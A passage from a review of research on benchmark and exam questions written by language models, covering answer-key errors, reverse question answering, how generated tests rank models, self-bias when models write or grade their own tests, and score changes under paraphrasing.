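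The average rating for factual accuracy was 4.18, but individual ratings varied widely. The published 95% interval for the average is 3.98 to 4.38, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 if Ito and colleagues calculated the interval in the usual way. With that average and standard deviation, at least one question in ten must have received a 1 or a 2, meaning it was unacceptable or needed major revision. Only one teacher rated each question, so we can't tell how often a second teacher would have agreed.

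Reviews of the whole literature are less informative than the number of studies they cover suggests. *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions* (Riehm, Nanji and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 studies in health education up to November 2024. Most were about GPT-3.5, and only five included human-written questions for comparison. Reviewers rated GPT-4's questions about as highly as human ones for relevance, clarity and the quality of the wrong options, but Riehm and colleagues classed the certainty of this evidence as very low and had no pooled comparison with human authors for accuracy.

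MedCalc-Bench, whose answer keys are model-derived, has the highest fault rate in these audits. It gives a model notes about a patient and asks for a clinical score, such as the patient's risk of bleeding. GPT-3.5 matched the notes with suitable scores, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts, and ordinary programs calculated the key. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) estimated that at least 27% of the 1,047 test items had a wrong key or could not be answered from the notes.

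That estimate comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which looked up the scoring rules and recalculated each key five times without seeing the original. Ye and colleagues accepted a new key if at least four of the five runs agreed. Three physicians on the team then worked out the answers to 50 items on which the old and new keys differed greatly. Their answers matched the original key on 20% of the items and the new key on 74%. The 20% figure is weak evidence about the benchmark as a whole, because Ye and colleagues chose items on which the keys disagreed. Gemini's keys also warrant caution, since the physicians rejected about a quarter of them on these difficult cases.

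Ye and colleagues found that the original answer keys understated the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 points. The formula for wrong keys gives a similar figure, about 20 points, for a model with a true accuracy of 75% if 27% of the keys are wrong and the model never matches a wrong key.

### When the answer comes first

A developer can also choose the answer first and ask a model for a question that fits it. In *Reverse Question Answering*, Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 on this task and on ordinary question answering, using 3,443 question-answer pairs. The answers were whole numbers between 100 and 999, numbers with a unit or noun, such as "523 AD", and names, some well known, such as Vincent van Gogh, and some obscure. In the reverse task, the models had to write a one-sentence question whose only possible answer was the given one.

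For numerical answers, the models were much less accurate at writing questions than at answering them. With plain numbers, the gap exceeded 80 percentage points for some models from the Llama 3 and Command R families. For textual answers, they were slightly more accurate at writing questions in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and text type. GPT-4o did most of the marking and agreed with human markers on about 90% of the written questions. Marking errors could therefore explain the small differences for textual answers, but not a gap of 80 points. A smaller sample marked by people showed the same pattern.

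Balepur and colleagues report that a model can write a question that doesn't match the answer it was given, then answer that question correctly. Given the answer 488, GPT-4 wrote a question about the sum of the first eight prime numbers, which it later correctly answered as 77. Given the answer "127 countries", Claude 3 Opus wrote a question about how many members of the United Nations have no veto in the Security Council, then correctly answered 188. This combination of an invalid question and a correct answer occurred in 33% of cases for Opus.

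Answering a question and writing one for a given answer require different work. A model can answer the question about primes by adding up the numbers, but to write it, the model must find a calculation that gives exactly 488. A plausible calculation may give a different result. Opus had learned the facts about the United Nations but did not use them to check its question against the required answer. GPT-4's accuracy at writing questions with numerical answers rose by about 15 points when researchers prompted it to reason step by step, but remained well below its accuracy at answering questions.

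The models also wrote more complicated questions than they needed to. Every whole number has a simple valid question, such as "What is 487 plus 1?" for 488. The valid questions were often this simple, like the square of 19, while the invalid ones often combined several steps. Balepur and colleagues suspect that the models learned to prefer complex output because people rate it highly in training. When the given answer was a number with a noun, many invalid questions had no definite answer. For "178 people", GPT-4 asked how many individuals had attended last year's community festival, without naming the festival.

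A developer can catch many of these faults by having the model answer its own question and checking that answer against the intended one. This check also rejects valid questions that the model cannot answer, so it tends to remove hard ones. Balepur and colleagues' results do not show how often current models make these mistakes. GPT-4o, one of the newest models they tested, was already much more consistent on numbers than most of the others.

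### Errors in established benchmarks

The faults in older tests, most of which people wrote, provide a baseline for judging the faults in model-written items. Vendrow and colleagues inspected the items that models had failed in 15 such tests. They called the corrected versions "platinum" benchmarks, meaning that a perfect score should be possible. Fault rates varied greatly among the tests, and the table shows the rates for seven of them.

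| Benchmark | Items in sample | Removed | Key corrected | Share of model errors due to faulty items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 48% |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 77% |
| MMLU high school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 | 5% |
| TabFact (reading tables) | 200 | 27 | 3 | 75% |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | 250 | 86 | 4 | 82% |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 250 | 41 | 6 | 77% |
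| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 10% |

The rate for SQuAD2.0 is high partly because its makers wanted questions that readers could not answer from the passage, and crowdworkers often wrote these by altering answerable ones. One worker changed "is" to "isn't", producing "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" People following a rewriting rule can evidently produce the same kind of nonsense as a model.

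After the revision, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3 on SVAMP and from 10.1 to 5.2 on GSM8K. The remaining errors were real failures by the models, which dated from 2024 and January 2025. On the 274 remaining GSM8K items, OpenAI's o1 made two errors and Mistral Small made 19. On Winograd the average fell only from 16.6 to 15.0, so most of the original errors there were real failures too.

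Once the faulty items were removed, Vendrow and colleagues could see patterns in the models' remaining errors, which would have been easy to dismiss as wrong answer keys on the original benchmark. Three models named the first event on more than 85% of similar questions that asked which of two events happened second. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division that had no remainder. It calculated that 4,422 pupils in buses of six need 737 buses, then answered 738, reasoning that there can't be a fraction of a bus. When the researchers wrote similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time.

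### What a reader of single questions can miss

Inspection works best for faults that are visible in the item or its source, such as a contradiction, a missing fact or a wrong calculation. Some wrong answer keys are hard to spot. *AI-generated multiple-choice questions in health science education* warns of outdated treatments and of regional practices presented as universal. A reviewer may accept these because they were once right or are right locally.

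**Difficulty.** Test-takers are needed to confirm how hard a question is, because experts can only estimate it. After both sets of emergency medicine questions were corrected, 24 doctors took them and answered 78% of GPT-4o's questions correctly, compared with 69% of the experts' questions. The true difference in difficulty may be larger, because the doctors took GPT-4o's set as a mock examination three weeks before the real one and so had more time to study for the experts' questions. Their scores on the two sets had a correlation of only 0.45, so the doctors ranked only roughly alike on the two sets.

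Other comparisons found no significant difference in difficulty, but they were often too small to rule one out. In *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, 159 people correctly answered 66% of the AI-written questions and 59% of the human-written ones. Each set had 25 questions, so the margin of error for the difference was about 11 points. The result is consistent with both equal difficulty and a gap as large as the one in Hong Kong.

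**Coverage.** Good questions can still make a poor test if they all ask about the same thing. Of GPT-4o's 100 emergency medicine questions, 14 covered the same disease as another question, compared with seven of the experts'. Only 16 of GPT-4o's questions required candidates to apply or analyse knowledge, compared with 44 of the experts', and the rest tested memory or basic understanding. Law and colleagues had not asked the model for questions that required harder kinds of thinking, so better instructions might narrow this gap.

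The crowdworkers who checked the tests of character noticed similar gaps. Many statements seemed to slightly reword others, and most expressed a trait in an extreme form. The test for psychopathy, for example, had plenty of statements about caring for others or having no remorse, but few in between. A worker who sees only one such statement has no reason to reject it. Perez and colleagues think their filter made the gaps worse, because the second model was most confident about the most typical statements.

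Readers may also miss a style that runs through a whole set of questions, as the researchers who compared the two sets of power-seeking questions found. Studies of exam questions give mixed results on whether people can recognise the ones a model wrote. *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions compared with human-authored items* found that people who took a 48-question mock exam in medical imaging could not tell which questions came from GPT-4o. In *Can students identify AI?*, medical students in Germany identified the source more often than chance, but with only moderate accuracy. Neither study shows whether the style affects scores. The clearest evidence that it can is the gap in Claude 3 Haiku's answers, but style and topic changed together in that comparison.

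### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The share of questions found faulty depends on what counts as a fault and which questions are sampled, so figures of 95% valid for questions about recent films and 91% for GSM8K word problems don't show that the film questions are better. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), human inspectors judged about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K items invalid. About 28 of those had grading problems, such as an automatic marker that rejects a correct answer in a different format. Only about two had an ambiguous question or a wrong key. Vendrow and colleagues found faults in 27 of their 300 GSM8K items, or 9%, although the text of their paper gives the share as 5%.

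Leaving out a criterion can change which of two tests appears to have the larger share of valid questions. The students who checked LiveCLKTBench did not look for a second correct option. The emergency medicine specialists who checked GPT-4o's 100 questions did, and found that 11 had no single correct answer. If the same share of LiveCLKTBench questions had this fault, independently of other faults, the valid share would fall from 95% to about 85%.

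The rates also depend on which items people checked. Perez and colleagues and Guo and colleagues had people check items that a model had already filtered, so their rates reflect the filter as much as the generator. Vendrow and colleagues looked only at items that some model had failed, so they missed faults in items that no model failed. They also removed 352 of 600 items from VQA v2.0, a test with questions about pictures, but many of these may have had no faults, because they worked with pairs of similar pictures and dropped both if either was ambiguous.

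Results are also hard to compare because studies differ in model version, instructions, subject and method of evaluation, according to *Can AI Write MCQs?*, a study in nursing education. A fair ranking needs the same people to apply the same criteria to random samples from both tests, without knowing who wrote which item. The Hong Kong audit came close but was not blinded.

When the criteria match, separate groups can agree closely. Vendrow and colleagues' sample of high school mathematics questions shared 100 items with an earlier revision by other experts, and the two groups reached the same verdict on 99. On the other, one of the earlier experts had replaced a correct answer in the key with a wrong one.

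## Tests built to the same specification by people and by different models

Researchers have people and models write questions to the same specification, then test the same models on both sets to see whether the generated test is as hard as the human-written one and ranks models in the same order. Inspecting single questions does not reveal either.

### How GPT-4-Turbo recreated two reading tests

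In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo (April 2024) recreate parts of two reading-comprehension tests that crowdworkers had written about Wikipedia passages. DROP questions require counting, arithmetic or comparison with the quantities in a passage. CondaQA questions are about what follows from a negated statement. For example, one CondaQA passage says that adult manatees lack incisors, canines and premolars, and the crowdworker asked whether a skull with premolars could belong to an adult manatee.

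Both tests also include small edits to detect models that rely on shortcuts. Each CondaQA question comes with four versions of its passage: the original, a paraphrase, a version in which the negation applies to something else (a scope edit), and a version without the negation (an affirmative edit). A model passes the bundle only if it answers the question correctly for all four. In DROP, a compositional edit adds a step of reasoning to the question. GPT-4-Turbo had to write both the questions and the edits.

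The crowdworkers' instructions worked poorly as prompts for GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 4 valid CondaQA questions out of 16 and 10 valid DROP questions out of 16. One of the three researchers judged validity against the original guidelines. A new CondaQA prompt, which told the model to find what the passage negates, undo the negation and consider what follows from that before writing a question, produced 6 valid questions out of 16. A new DROP prompt produced only 4.

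Filtering helped more. GPT-4-Turbo wrote eight questions per passage, and the researchers kept the first one that passed a series of checks, each run as a separate model call. For CondaQA, checking that the question was about the negation, asked for an implication and had an allowed type of answer raised the count to 11 of 16. Filtering out questions that merely restated the negation raised it to 13. For DROP, checks for complex reasoning, double questions and answer type brought the count to 7. Adding examples of nine kinds of numerical reasoning to the prompt raised it to 12, and filtering out questions that needed outside knowledge raised it to 16. Adding a similar list of reasoning types to the CondaQA prompt cut the count from 13 to 6, so a prompt change that helps with one test may hurt with another.

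On larger samples, 102 of 115 DROP questions (88.7%) and 83 of 114 CondaQA questions (72.8%) were valid. All 16 DROP questions in the earlier, smaller sample were valid, but that result is compatible with a true rate as low as about 79%, so the prompt need not have got worse. Selection also contributed to the decline, because Gill and colleagues picked the prompt that did best on a small sample, which favours prompts that scored well by chance. Six of the seven final prompts for questions and edits had a lower validity rate on the larger sample, with the largest drop, from 81.2% to 65.0%, for compositional edits.

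### What 16 researchers noticed

Gill and colleagues then showed 16 natural language processing researchers pairs of items, one generated and one human-written, in random order and without saying which was which. The researchers judged whether each item was valid and which of the two better met the guidelines.

| Item | Generated, valid according to the 16 researchers | Generated, valid according to the author | Human-written, valid according to the 16 researchers |
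|---|---|---|---|
| CondaQA question | 64.5% | 77.4% | 58.1% |
| CondaQA paraphrase edit | 77.4% | 90.3% | 64.5% |
| CondaQA scope edit | 64.5% | 87.1% | 61.3% |
| CondaQA affirmative edit | 83.9% | 93.5% | 90.3% |
| DROP question | 81.2% | 84.4% | 78.1% |
| DROP compositional edit | 78.1% | 53.1% | 84.4% |

Gill and colleagues conclude that researchers generally preferred the generated items, perhaps because these were simpler and followed the guidelines more literally. The evidence for a preference is weak. Each row of results covers 31 or 32 pairs, and the validity counts for generated and human-written items never differ by more than four. For CondaQA questions, researchers preferred the generated version in 11 pairs and the human-written version in 10. For DROP's compositional edits, they preferred the human-written version in 11 pairs and the generated version in 6. The results do support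 the weaker conclusion that experts who read the two sets side by side saw no sign that the generated set was worse.

The gap between the author and the researchers is larger. The author accepted 27 of 31 generated scope edits and the researchers accepted 20, but the author was much stricter on compositional edits. The author rejected one that asked for the share of Ukrainians who are not Christians plus the share who are non-believers or atheists, because the two groups overlap to an unknown extent. The author suspected that the researchers had noticed only the additional step. The author did not judge any human-written items, so there are no equivalent rates for human writers to compare with the headline rates of 88.7% and 72.8%. By the researchers' standard, the crowdworkers' CondaQA questions were no better than the model's.

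Problems written by newer models have also been rated highly. In *CHIMERA* (2026), model judges that were not shown the source ranked problems by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro above human-written ones from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. The generated problems were meant for training, and the judges were not people, so the result applies only loosely here.

### Easier questions and a different order

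To compare scores, Gill and colleagues had three crowdworkers answer each generated question and kept the questions on which at least two agreed. They also left out questions that the author had found invalid. This left 59 CondaQA questions, 44 of them with a complete bundle, and 66 DROP questions. Seven models from six families took the generated and human-written sets five times each.

On DROP, all seven models scored significantly higher on the generated questions. On CondaQA, most did, but Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher on the human-written set, significantly so for full bundles and affirmative edits. Gill and colleagues looked for a reason in the models' answers and found none. The models' ranking on DROP differed between the two sets by a single swap. On CondaQA, the ranking was not preserved, and for full bundles it was closer to reversed.

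Some of the generated questions are clearly simpler than the crowdworkers' questions. In CondaQA, the generated questions average 18 words and the crowdworkers' average 27. For a DROP passage about an American football game, the crowdworker asked how many yards longer the last touchdown was than the first. GPT-4-Turbo's question was how many touchdowns Kevin Smith scored, and the answer is in the passage, which describes his last one as "his second of the game". DROP's guidelines forbid questions that the passage answers directly.

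The size of the DROP gap depends on which human-written questions are used for comparison. GPT-4o scored 83.9 on the questions GPT-4-Turbo generated, 62.8 on human-written questions from a set that experts had already edited, and 83.1 on 1,000 ordinary DROP questions. The generated questions were therefore about as hard for GPT-4o as ordinary DROP questions. Gill and colleagues considered whether the expert-edited set was harder because more of its answers were numbers, which earn no partial credit, but the generated set had an even higher share of numeric answers.

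Gill and colleagues also screened the two sets unevenly, removing invalid and ambiguous items from the generated set but not from the DROP originals. Vendrow and colleagues found many faulty items in DROP. One human-written question in Gill and colleagues' examples asks how many yards the quarterback Philip Rivers "completed", but the passage gives only his three touchdown passes, which total 65 yards, and not his other passes. A model can understand the passage and still fail such a question, so faults may be part of the reason the crowdworkers' questions were harder.

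The specifications also differed slightly. DROP's crowdworkers had to write questions that an early reading model, BiDAF, could not answer. Gill and colleagues did not apply this rule to GPT-4-Turbo because of doubts about tests built against a particular model, so only the crowdworkers had this incentive to write hard questions.

Gill and colleagues also note that they studied only two tests and one generator, and that a better prompt might exist. Their prompts split the work into small steps, each with its own check, which may have made the questions more valid but easier. They did not measure how varied the questions were. They think asking for harder questions would not be an easy fix, because people would have to validate and answer each new batch to find out how hard it was.

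### YourBench and the recreation of MMLU

*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) found almost the opposite. They recreated seven subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional knowledge, using a few Wikipedia pages per subject and less than $15 of computing. Their system has several models write questions about a document and quote the text that supports each answer. A program discards questions whose quotations do not closely match the document, and merges near-duplicates.

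Eight Llama and Qwen models from 2023 and 2024 took both versions. Their average scores were about 8 points lower on the new version but ranked the models in the same order, a rank correlation of 1.00. Averages recalculated from the paper's scores by subject give this order. The averages printed in the paper do not match those scores, and would put Qwen2.5 7B second on the new test but fourth on the original. The models in second, third and fourth place on the new test are only half a point apart, and each average has a standard error of almost a point, so the perfect agreement involved some luck. Nearly 6 points separate the same three models on the original test, so the new test is worse at telling them apart.

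The claim that the new version is harder also needs checking. The table shows the eight models' average score in each subject, calculated from Shashidhar and colleagues' results.

| Subject | Original MMLU | YourBench version |
|---|---|---|
| Social science | 83.4% | 47.7% |
| World religions | 81.1% | 52.7% |
| Astronomy | 75.3% | 66.7% |
| International law | 79.4% | 77.2% |
| Nutrition | 75.3% | 77.7% |
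| Anatomy | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Virology | 51.4% | 57.8% |

Two subjects account for the whole difference. Across the other five, the new version was about a point easier. In social science, the best model scored 91% on the original and 52% on the new version, and six of the other seven models were within 6 points of it. Scores this low could mean that the questions covered obscure details of the chosen pages, or that many answer keys were wrong. If the best model's true accuracy were still 91% and it never matched a wrong key, about 43% of the keys would have to be wrong. Nobody reported a human check of these questions.

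Shashidhar and colleagues report that about 85% of their generated questions were valid, but they measured this on other material, 2,000 questions that 26 models wrote about documents published after March 2025. Twenty annotators judged the questions, with three rating each one. A question counted as valid if a majority found it clear, sensible and answerable from the document and the quoted text. The written criteria do not include whether the answer key was correct.

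Among the models whose rates the paper highlights, validity ranged from 96% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 81% for Qwen2.5 32B. Shashidhar and colleagues also measured variety, or how widely a model's questions spread over different meanings, on a scale from 0 to 1. On this measure o3-mini scored lowest, at 0.26, and Qwen2.5 32B scored highest, at 0.93. DeepSeek V3 reached 90% validity and a variety score of 0.90, so the trade-off is not inevitable. But a developer who picks a generator for validity alone may get a set of safe, similar questions.

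### Why one study kept the ranking and the other lost it

The numbers of questions and the differences between the models probably explain most of the disagreement. The standard errors in the YourBench results imply that it used more than 5,000 new questions. The models it ranked had scored from 50% to 85% on the original test, so even a crude test would get most of the order right. Gill and colleagues ranked seven strong models with 59 CondaQA questions, where a score of 75% has a margin of error of about 11 points. With 44 bundles, the margin is about 15 points. On the complete original test, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B are 6 points apart in accuracy and 3 points apart on full bundles, so a reversed order means little. Running each model five times reduces the randomness in its answers but cannot make up for a shortage of questions.

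This would also explain why the ranking was preserved on DROP. The DROP and CondaQA tests used the same generator, the same seven models and a similar number of questions, but o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B are 13 points apart on DROP's original questions.

The task may also matter. MMLU mostly tests recall, and larger and newer models tend to score higher in every subject, so almost any broad set of factual questions would rank them similarly. CondaQA tests a narrow skill that is less closely tied to model size. The two studies cannot separate this explanation from the statistical one, because the tasks with larger gaps between models were also the ones where the ranking stayed the same.

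Differences in source text explain less. Gill and colleagues used the same passages as the original tests but did not reproduce the CondaQA ranking, while Shashidhar and colleagues used new pages and did reproduce the original ranking. Other evidence on questions written from documents is mixed. According to *SHELF* (2026), a study of machine-written library records, Majurski and Matuszek found that such tests can reproduce the rankings of human-made ones. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compared five models in systems that look up documents before answering. When the look-up method was held constant, the models ranked differently on generated and human-written questions, and Kendall's tau was sometimes negative. With so few models and only 94 to 100 questions per test, chance could again explain some of the disagreement.

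The same results can look better or worse depending on the ranking measure. Across all 56 combinations of model and subject in YourBench, the rank correlation between the two versions of the test was only 0.30, mostly because some subjects became easier or harder for every model. Within social science, where scores fell furthest, the two versions still agreed on 25 of the 28 pairs of models. A shift that affects all models alike is acceptable to a developer choosing between models, but not to one who wants to know whether a model is better at virology than at social science.

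### When the generator takes its own test

If a model writes the questions and their keys, it may do better on them than other models of equal ability. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measured this advantage for question answering in mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. Tests differ in difficulty, so they first divide a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test. Self-bias is the difference between two such ratios:

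self-bias = (relative score on the model's own test) − (relative score on a human-written test)

Suppose a model scores 66% on its own test, where the reference models average 60%, and 50% on the human-written test, where they average 50%. Its relative scores are 1.10 and 1.00, so its self-bias is 0.10, or 6 percentage points on its own test (a tenth of the reference average).

Among seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in general knowledge. Yuan and colleagues found signs that some models had been trained on the human-written tests used for comparison, MATH and MMLU-Pro. This raises those models' scores on the human-written tests and makes them look worse by comparison on every generated test. Contamination cannot explain the averages, because the seven models are also the reference group and their relative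 scores therefore average 1 on every test. Any boost that contamination gives some models on a human-written test lowers the others' relative scores by the same total amount, so the effect cancels out when self-bias is averaged over all seven.

Yuan and colleagues then tried to separate three causes. They isolated style by having a model rephrase human-written questions while keeping the human-written keys. They isolated subject matter by using questions from the model and having o3-mini, as a stand-in for human annotators, rephrase them and supply the keys. They isolated wrong keys by having the model supply the keys for human-written questions.

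| Cause of self-bias | Mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Style of the questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Subject matter of the questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong keys that the model repeats | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Measured self-bias | 0.103 | 0.058 |

Wrong answer keys are the largest cause of self-bias in both subjects, because a model taking its own test often repeats the mistakes it made in the key. The three parts add up to more than the measured self-bias, so they are not exact shares of it. One possible reason is that models make more mistakes on human-written mathematics questions than on their own, which would inflate the figure for wrong keys.

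*SILENCER* addresses each cause by having the generators share their lists of topics, rephrase one another's questions, and revise their answer keys after seeing the other models' answers. In the main mathematics experiment, all three steps together lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Revising the keys had a limited effect because it corrected few of them. The share of keys that o3-mini judged correct rose from 87.7% to 89.2%.

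Combining questions from several generators into one test lowered self-bias to 0.022, or to 0.014 when generators whose results agreed better with the combined test contributed more questions. Most of this reduction comes from dilution, since a model that writes a third of the test can benefit from its own mistakes on only a third of the questions. Self-bias was 0.031 with three generators and 0.008 with seven. The correlation with scores on the human-written test also rose, from 0.79 to 0.94 in mathematics and from 0.65 to 0.81 in common sense.

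Studies of model families find smaller effects or none. For *DevBench* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote 684 programming tasks. Models did not score systematically higher on tasks written by a model from their own family, and the three sets of tasks ranked models similarly, with correlations of at least 0.91. In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), where models look for the sentence or passage that does not fit a text, the average family advantage was close to zero for all four families. The family effects in BenchBench are also smaller than the self-bias Yuan and colleagues found. One reason may be that a model is more likely to repeat its own mistakes than those of other models in its family. The DevBench tasks also went through automatic validation and human review, which should remove many of the wrong answer keys that could favor the model that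 wrote them.

### Writing the test and grading it

Translations and open-ended answers have no single correct answer, so a model often grades them too. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied tests in which one model writes the texts, translates them and grades the translations. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, with 200 texts for each pair of languages. Their main results are for translation into English from Bemba, Luo, Aymara and Kurdish, for which models have relatively little training data.

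Their measure uses ranks, with 1 as the best of three. Self-bias is the rank a model gets on its own test minus the average rank it gets on the other two models' tests. A value of −0.5 means that the model ranks half a place better on its own test than on the others. These values have no simple conversion to the ratios in *SILENCER*. Because the other two models' tests serve as the reference, the measure also can't show whether a model's own test ranks it too high or the other tests rank it too low.

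Xu and colleagues measured the bias from writing alone by replacing the grader with MetricX-QE, an automatic translation metric unrelated to the three models. They used texts written by people to measure the bias from grading alone.

| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Grades the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
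| Does both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Each of the three models ranked itself first, on average across the four languages, when it both wrote the texts and did the grading. Xu and colleagues say that the two biases compound. The combined bias was larger than the bias from writing alone for all three models, but it was larger than the bias from grading human-written texts only for Claude. It was smaller for Gemini and GPT-4.1. The texts differ between the two conditions, so the figures cannot simply be added, but they give little support to a general claim that each bias amplifies the other.

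Xu and colleagues trace the writing bias to repetitive text in languages in which the models are weaker. In Bemba and Aymara, 22.3% of Gemini's texts repeated phrases many times, and one Aymara text repeated a single word more than 50 times. They suggest that a model handles its own broken text better than other models do. The evidence is slight. Of Gemini's 52 repetitive Aymara texts, 47 were still repetitive after Gemini translated them, compared with 49 after each of the other models did. The difference was clearer in Bemba, where 30 of 37 texts were still repetitive after Gemini's translation, 32 after GPT-4.1's and 35 after Claude's.

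The choice of language made a larger difference. When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias stayed within 0.15 of zero. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had the models write and grade open-ended prompts in the style of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Gemini's self-bias was −0.02 with English prompts and −0.39 with Bemba prompts. GPT-4.1 was an exception, with a self-bias of about −0.21 in English, Korean and Bemba. Xu and colleagues did not separate writing from grading for these open-ended tasks.

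Three changes to the procedure had different effects:

- **No reference translation.** In the standard procedure, a model writes a text together with a model translation of it, which may lead it to choose texts it can translate well. When the models wrote only the texts, self-bias did not disappear. For Bemba it shrank from −0.59 to −0.52 for Gemini but grew from −0.62 to −0.76 for Claude.
- **More varied texts.** Xu and colleagues kept the 50 texts out of 200 that had the least in common with the model's other texts. Compared with a random 50, this reduced the writing bias from −0.21 to −0.17 for Gemini and from −0.24 to −0.20 for GPT-4.1, and removed it for Claude. When the models also graded, it helped Gemini but made almost no difference to the other two.
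- **An independent grader.** The first and last rows of the table show the effect of handing the grading to MetricX-QE. Claude's self-bias shrinks from −0.550 to −0.093, Gemini's is halved, and GPT-4.1's changes little.

Self-bias also matters less when the models under test differ widely in ability. For Bemba, all three models ranked three weaker open models, Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Large and Qwen3 32B, in the same order, and gave Gemma, the best of the three, average ranks between 1.11 and 1.16. A developer can therefore use a leading model to rank much weaker ones with some confidence, but should not use it to rank models of similar ability when it is one of them.

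## What happens to scores when questions are paraphrased

A paraphrase is meant to keep the original question's meaning and correct answer, so a model that responds only to meaning should score the same on both versions. Most studies find a small drop in the average score, but many more changes in the answers to individual questions than that drop suggests. Either result can come from the model or from paraphrases that changed the meaning.

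### Six multiple-choice tests in new words

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models, almost all open models from 2024 or earlier, on about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and the school-science test ARC-C. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, while the answer options and their order stayed the same. Each model's answer was the option number it gave the highest probability, so the answers did not depend on random sampling.

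On average, a model gave the same answer to all six wordings for 70–85% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Six of the models probably inflate this average by always picking the same option, whatever the wording. They scored about 24% overall and had nearly identical scores on every benchmark, as models that did this would.

Lunardi and colleagues built 1,000 versions of each benchmark by picking one of the six wordings at random for every question. On MMLU, 28 models scored higher on the original than on the middle half of these versions, five scored within that range, and one scored below it. These counts are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so by a rough calculation the middle half of the versions would span only about 0.2 points, and a model could count as worse after losing a few tenths of a point.

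Accuracy averaged 54% on the paraphrases. On the original questions, it averaged 59% if each benchmark is weighted equally and 55% if each question is. The paper doesn't report the average drop in accuracy, but these figures put it between about 1 and 5 percentage points, depending on how the 54% was calculated.

Paraphrasing the questions barely changed the ranking of the models. Kendall's tau between the original and paraphrased rankings was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so no more than about 5% of the pairs of models changed places. A stable ranking was easy to achieve because the models' average scores ranged widely, from 24% to 87%.

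A split of 28 models against one is too lopsided to be chance. But all the models answered the same paraphrased questions, so a modest number of faulty paraphrases could have lowered almost every score. Lunardi and colleagues did not check the paraphrases by hand and leave that to future work. As indirect evidence that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, they report that models gave more distinct answers as the number of paraphrases grew, and that accuracy was the same on the first paraphrase as on the fifth. Neither result shows that the meaning was kept. The number of distinct answers can never fall as paraphrases are added, and two sets with equally many faulty paraphrases would give equal accuracy.

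Two of the prompt's instructions to GPT-4o mini give some reason to doubt the paraphrases. One was to avoid negations, which is hard when a question asks which option is *not* true. The other was to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". Every HellaSwag item is an unfinished scene, so a paraphrase that completes it may no longer fit any of the options.

### A stable average can hide unstable answers

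Faghih and colleagues used questions without options and filtered their paraphrases more carefully. They tested 13 models, from small Llama and Qwen models to GPT-4.1, on samples from four datasets: 1,129 questions from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, 511 from TruthfulQA, 989 from GSM8K and 152 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Each paraphrase went through four steps:

1. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the question, following a cue such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a casual tone".
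2. A program discarded versions that shared 80% or more of their words with the original.
3. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the two versions asked the same thing, which means that it marked its own work.
4. A smaller model, trained to recognise when one text follows from another, checked that each version followed from the other.

GSM8K questions ended up with about eight paraphrases each. The models answered without random sampling, so changes in their answers came from the wording.

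Four measures describe the results. Let N be the number of questions and n_i the number of wordings of question i, where wording 0 is the original. Let c_ij be 1 if the model answers wording j of question i correctly and 0 otherwise.

- **Accuracy on the original** = (1/N) Σ_i c_i0
- **Average accuracy** = (1/N) Σ_i (1/n_i) Σ_j c_ij
- **Accuracy on at least one wording** = the share of questions with some c_ij = 1
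- **Accuracy on all wordings** = the share of questions with every c_ij = 1

A small invented example shows how they can differ. A model answers five questions, each in its original form and in four paraphrases.

| Question | Original | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 | Paraphrase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right | right |
| B | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
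| C | wrong | right | right | wrong | right |
| D | right | right | right | right | right |
| E | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The model answers three questions correctly in every column, so it scores 60% on each wording and on average. But it answers 80% of the questions correctly in at least one wording and only 40% in every wording. On questions B and C, the original wording gives the opposite of the most common result.

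The real data look similar. Average accuracy was mostly within 5 points of accuracy on the original, and the largest change was a 7.3-point drop. The other two measures were much further apart, as these results for TruthfulQA show.

| Model | Original | Average | At least one wording | All wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
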